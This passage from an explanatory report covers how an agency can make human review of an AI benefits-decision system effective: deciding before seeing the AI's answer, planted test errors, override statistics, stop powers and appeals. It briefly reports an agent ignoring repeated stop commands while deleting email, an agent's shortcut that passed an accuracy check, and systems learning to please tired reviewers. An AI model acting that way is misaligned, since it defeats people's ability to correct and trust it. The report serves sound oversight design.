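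## Making the human's review count

Choosing the right files puts errors in front of reviewers, who must still recognise them. In the disability agency's best batch of 10,000 claims, reviewers who recognise half of the errors correct 600. They would correct 960 if they recognised 80 per cent and 240 if they recognised 20 per cent. The agency can raise the share of errors they recognise by changing what reviewers see and when, and by making it easier for them to disagree with the system. Some of these changes have experimental support, while others rest mostly on argument.

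### Deciding before seeing the proxy's answer

To reduce anchoring, the agency can first show a reviewer the file without the proxy's decision. She records a provisional decision, then sees the proxy's and keeps or changes her own. The agency stores both her entries so it can check later whether seeing the proxy's decision changed hers, and whether it should have.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this design on 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at pictures of meals and picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, with help from a simulated AI that was right 75 per cent of the time. Some saw its suggestion and an explanation at once. Others had to decide first, wait 30 seconds or click a button before seeing either. When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion at once picked the right ingredient 8 per cent of the time, compared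 with 27 per cent for people who faced one of the three obstacles. The obstacles did not differ significantly from one another. People who had no AI were right 49 per cent of the time, so the obstacles restored less than half of the lost accuracy. Over all the questions, the obstacles made no significant difference to accuracy.

Specialists behave differently. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's answers immediately, and eight saw them only after making a provisional diagnosis. On the findings that experts usually agree about, those who decided first were right more often when the AI was wrong (66 against 62 per cent) and less often when it was right (94 against 96 per cent). Deciding first took no extra time. After seeing the AI's answers, these eight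 changed only 70 of their own 10,560, although the AI was more accurate than they were.

These differences are small for so few participants. If they are real, the design would do harm when the proxy is accurate. If a proxy were right in 98 per cent of 10,000 files, reviewers who decided first would catch 8 more errors but introduce 196 more. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) describes the same trade-off in other research, in which deciding first reduces reliance on wrong advice but also leads experts to make less use of good advice. An agency could limit the harm by sending disagreements to a second official instead of letting the reviewer's first answer stand.

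It could also ask reviewers how sure they are. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found, in an exploratory analysis of 27 people, that those who disagreed with an AI adopted its answer 81.8 per cent of the time when they were least confident and 35.9 per cent when they were most confident. If a reviewer was sure of her decision and still switched to the proxy's, it would be worth asking why.

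In a quicker version, the reviewer settles one part of the claim, such as how often the claimant can walk 200 metres, without seeing the proxy's answer. Somebody still has to choose which part matters. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) gives some support for this approach. On 122 questions where a model had low confidence, showing people its two leading answers helped them when the model was right but not meaningfully when it was wrong. People who solved parts of a question without seeing the model's answers did not show that imbalance.

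### Giving the reviewer the original record

A provisional decision isn't independent if the reviewer bases it on the proxy's one-page summary. She needs to read the doctor's letters themselves before she reads the summary.

*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report for the research institute Data & Society, describes an error visible only in the underlying work. Scientists in a biology laboratory asked an AI agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. The agent should have averaged each fly's speed and then averaged across the flies, but it used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to be typical, so the result passed the laboratory's accuracy check. The scientists found the shortcut when they examined how the agent had reached the result. Similarly, a proxy that ignores the words "on a good day" will be right about every claimant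 who can walk 200 metres every day.

Reading a system's intermediate steps takes time. Passi and Singh cite a system in which five agents exchanged 90 messages totalling 7,230 words to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents. They recommend letting users click on part of an output to see the steps behind it. This would help a reviewer check what the proxy used, but clicking on "200 metres" would not take her to a physiotherapist's note that the proxy had ignored. She also needs to be able to search the whole file, including the pages the proxy never cited.

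### Making disagreement as easy as agreement

The UK Home Office uses a program called IPIC to recommend migrants for immigration decisions or enforcement action. The campaign group Privacy International reports in *Automating the hostile environment* that officials have to explain why they reject a recommendation but not why they accept one, and have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance. It obtained these details through freedom of information requests, and argues that officials with heavy caseloads will tend to accept recommendations. In a statement reproduced by the ICO, Britain's information regulator, the Home Office replied that it encourages staff to reject inappropriate recommendations and sets no targets for acceptances or rejections. Neither side gives figures on how often officials accept recommendations, so the effect of the different rules for accepting and rejecting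 remains unmeasured.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends requiring reviewers to give a written reason for agreeing as well as for disagreeing, and auditing a sample of the agreements. If the agency's two reviewers confirmed 9,900 of 10,000 decisions and spent two minutes on each reason, they would use about a tenth of their working year. They might also paste in the same sentence every time. The agency could instead ask them to quote the passage that counts most strongly against the decision they are confirming. A reviewer who had just copied out "on a good day" would find it harder to approve the refusal without thinking.

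Requiring equal paperwork for agreeing and disagreeing won't help a reviewer who expects to be penalized for disagreeing. Mitchell and colleagues' position paper on AI agents recommends removing productivity targets that discourage scrutiny and keeping oversight away from anyone who benefits when a decision goes through. An agency following this advice would not let a manager with a savings target rate the people who review refusals. The reviewer also needs the legal power to replace the system's decision with her own, which Australia's aged-care delegates lack.

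Reviewers with this freedom sometimes overturn correct decisions. A senior official should reread a sample of overrides and tell the reviewers what she found. If her findings affect their pay, though, reviewers may go back to clicking "confirm".

### Limiting caseloads and keeping skills alive

A reviewer who spends 20 minutes on each file can read 24 files in an eight-hour day. That limit is easy to keep until the queue grows. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) warns that a surge of warnings from AI monitors could greatly lengthen the time people take to review and fix problems. The agency should decide in advance how to handle too many claims, for instance by borrowing staff or paying some claimants provisionally. Otherwise its reviewers will probably read faster to keep up.

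Mitchell and colleagues also propose compulsory breaks, shifts for long tasks, and rotation between work with and without AI. They ran no experiment, and the studies they cite for breaks and rotation concern sustained attention and older automated systems. The idea that the same schedules would help benefits reviewers is still a guess, but it would be easy to test.

Regular practice without the proxy addresses the loss of skill that Bainbridge predicted. If the agency's two reviewers spent one day in ten deciding claims from scratch, they would decide about 1,000 a year and review 1,000 fewer of the proxy's decisions. The agency would partly make up for the lost reviews if it chose the practice files at random, because it could then compare the reviewers' decisions with the proxy's. Where the decisions differed, a third person would have to establish which was right, and this would also give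 the reviewers the feedback they rarely get.

### Planting known errors

An agency can't tell from any of these designs whether its reviewers notice mistakes. It can't tell from a checklist either, because it could satisfy every item while its reviewers caught nothing. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) contrasts checklist items, such as whether the overseer has a stop button, with tests of whether overseers detect wrong outputs and correctly override them.

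Mitchell and colleagues propose planting known errors, which they call *canaries*, in an agent's output. They cite research on airport baggage screening, where software inserts images of dangerous objects into X-rays of bags. If a reviewer misses too many canaries, her employer can give her a break, different work or more training.

*Known Good, Known Bad* (2026), a protocol for testing AI judgement in science, sets out steps an agency could adapt. Experienced officials establish the right answer to a closed claim and keep a verified copy. They then introduce a single error, for example by removing "on a good day" from the proxy's summary and attaching a refusal. The agency changes the identifying details and puts the claim in the ordinary queue. If the reviewer confirms the refusal, the software stops it before any letter goes out.

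The detection rate the agency measures depends on where it plants the errors. Suppose an AI checker flags 60 per cent of the proxy's errors, people see only the flagged claims, and they recognise half of the errors they see. The agency would measure a detection rate of 50 per cent if it planted errors in the reviewers' queue, but only 30 per cent if it planted them at the start of the process, because reviewers would never see the 40 per cent that the checker missed. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* recommends measuring the whole process, by the share of planted flaws that neither AI monitors nor people identify.

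Planted errors show only how well a reviewer catches the kinds of mistake that somebody thought to plant. She may be good at spotting altered distances but bad at spotting missing pages. She may also learn to recognise the artificial files, so the agency has to vary them and base new ones on errors found in audits and appeals. Reviewing a hundred planted files would take about 33 hours, plus the time to prepare them.

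Mitchell and colleagues also suggest signals that are easier to collect, such as whether a reviewer's time per case falls while her approval rate stays the same, or whether she stops asking for more evidence when the stakes rise. These signals are indirect. A reviewer may read faster because she has become more skilled, and if she knows her manager is timing her, she can leave a file open without reading it. They warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance and that employers could use the data to judge performance.

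### What a 1 per cent override rate can mean

Suppose the agency's log for the year shows that its reviewers read 10,000 decisions and overrode 100. Every entry has a name, a time and a reason. The agency head could take the 1 per cent override rate as evidence that the proxy is 99 per cent accurate and the reviewers are doing their job. But two very different situations would produce the same log:

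| | Accurate proxy, attentive reviewers | Weaker proxy, inattentive reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions reviewed | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Proxy's errors | 111 | 500 |
| Share of errors recognised | 90% | 20% |
| Overrides in the log | 100 | 100 |
| Errors left | 11 | 400 |
| Planted errors caught, out of 100 | About 90 | About 20 |

The agency head can tell them apart only by the last row. If the planted errors are about as hard to spot as the real ones, she can estimate how many errors the proxy made by dividing the number of correct overrides by the detection rate. That gives 100 ÷ 0.9, or about 111, for the attentive reviewers and 100 ÷ 0.2, or 500, for the inattentive ones.

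With only 100 planted errors, the estimate is rough. If reviewers catch 20 of them, their true detection rate could plausibly be from 13 to 29 per cent, which puts the proxy's errors between about 350 and 770. Even 350 is three times the estimate that would follow if an attentive team had found the same number of real errors.

The table's figures also hold only if every override was right. Rereading all 100 would take a senior official about 33 hours. If she found that the inattentive reviewers had been wrong in half of them, they would have caught only 50 real errors, and the estimate of the proxy's errors would fall to 250. The reviewers would have missed 200 of those and introduced 50 new errors.

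### Overseeing an agent before, during and after its work

A review queue works only if decisions wait for a reviewer, but an agent may carry out dozens of steps before anyone looks. Passi and Singh therefore divide oversight into steering the agent beforehand, monitoring it while it runs and auditing it afterwards. Their evidence comes from fieldwork in one laboratory and from interviews, and they did not measure whether any of these practices reduces errors. Passi also co-wrote the paper with Mitchell, so agreement between the two works is not independent support.

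Steering means setting an agent's permissions and telling it how to do the task. The laboratory's scientists disagreed about how much to tell it. Short instructions left the agent to guess the method, but by giving detailed ones the scientists risked doing the difficult thinking for it. An agency head faces a similar choice, because spelling out every exception for variable illnesses would mean writing the decision tree herself.

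People who monitor an agent can intervene before a mistake spreads, but nobody can read everything it does as it happens. Passi and Singh therefore recommend showing a few informative signs. One scientist checked an analysis of walking flies by plotting the left and right legs, which should move alternately. The check was quick, but the plot would still look plausible if the agent labelled every movement one video frame off.

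Auditing afterwards can uncover a faulty method, as it did with the single fly, but it comes too late to prevent an irreversible action. It also needs reliable records, and Passi and Singh warn against treating the agent's own account of its reasoning as a reliable record.

### The power to stop the system

A reviewer who sees the same mistake in five files needs the power to act on the system that made it, as well as to correct the files. Passi and Singh recommend that organisations specify who can halt an agent, revoke its access or require it to repeat its work. They also point out that a pause button is useless to someone who cannot tell when to press it. Santoro (2026), in *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, proposes setting thresholds in advance for when a system must be reviewed or temporarily shut down. Both proposals are based on argument rather than trials.

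At the disability agency, five overrides in a week for the same reason could trigger a suspension of all refusals that depend on the rule involved. Any reviewer could order a one-day suspension, and the agency head would have to decide whether to extend it. Suspending one kind of refusal is more realistic than switching off the whole proxy, which handles about 400 claims every working day. Some valid refusals would be delayed, and the agency would need enough trained people to decide the suspended claims.

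The stop also has to work when the agent ignores commands. *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* (Huang, 2026), a student essay, recounts how a Meta researcher's AI agent began deleting her email in bulk. She told it to stop several times from her phone, but it continued until she ended the process manually. An agency should be able to cut off a proxy's access to payments and outgoing letters directly, and should rehearse doing so.

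### Appeals as a separate detector

The man who lost his disability claim knows how far he can walk on a bad day. If the proxy, its AI checker and the human reviewer all missed this, he can still bring it to the agency's attention by appealing. But an appeal works only if he knows there is a decision to challenge, understands the reasons for it and reaches a person who can decide the claim afresh.

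The weak point in human review is often that the people affected aren't told about the tool. Privacy International's *PI alerts regulator about the use of algorithms by the UK Government* describes an August 2025 complaint alleging that migrants cannot challenge the Home Office's tools because it does not adequately inform them about those tools. Lawyers quoted by Privacy International had seen no evidence that the Home Office told people about IPIC, and had found records in which officials accepted its recommendations without giving reasons. The Home Office maintains that IPIC only makes recommendations, but a person who doesn't know about a recommendation cannot point out that it was based on the wrong file.

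The reasons for a decision should identify the evidence. "You do not meet the mobility criteria" gives the applicant nothing to check, but "your doctor's letter states that you can walk 200 metres" lets him compare the claim with the letter. The official who hears his appeal should read that letter before she sees the earlier decision.

Appeals still miss most errors. Suppose 1,500 of the proxy's 2,000 errors are wrong refusals and 500 are wrong awards. If 20 per cent of the wrongly refused claimants appeal and 80 per cent of those succeed, appeals correct 240 errors, or 12 per cent of the total. Appeals reveal none of the wrong awards, because claimants have no reason to contest a decision in their favour. The people who don't appeal may also be the ones who most need the benefit. If the proxy misjudges an illness that causes exhaustion, many of the people it refuses will be too exhausted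 to appeal.

### Correcting the rule as well as the file

If the man wins and the agency corrects only his file, the proxy will ignore the same phrase in the next letter. Santoro argues that review at the end of a process deals with the effects of earlier choices about what a system should optimise and which data it uses. To trace errors back to those choices, the agency has to combine its records of overrides and successful appeals and sort them by cause. Otherwise, thirty overrides in one office and forty appeals in another may each look like unrelated mistakes.

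*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes a record for AI-generated research work. For each output, a company would note whether and how a person reviewed it, how much AI helped with the review, what defects were found, how serious they were and how long each took to find. A benefits agency could keep a similar record and add the rule the proxy applied, any passage it misread and the model version.

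Each month the agency head would receive the recurring causes of error, with a few complete files for each. Engineers can fix a program that misreads scanned numbers without asking her. But she has to decide how much weight the phrase "on a good day" should carry, because that is a policy question. The agency should then test the new instruction on closed files and reopen the affected claims, including those of people who never appealed.

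The agency also has to be careful about what data it uses to train the proxy. Mitchell and colleagues warn that a system trained on people's approvals may learn to produce whatever tired reviewers accept. Independently checked decisions are safer training data than a log of approvals.

The principal may not use the information she is sent, as the department's response to the Robodebt tribunal decisions showed. An agency could require its head to respond in writing to each recurring cause of error by a fixed date. The agency could then refer any causes she has not addressed to an outside auditor.
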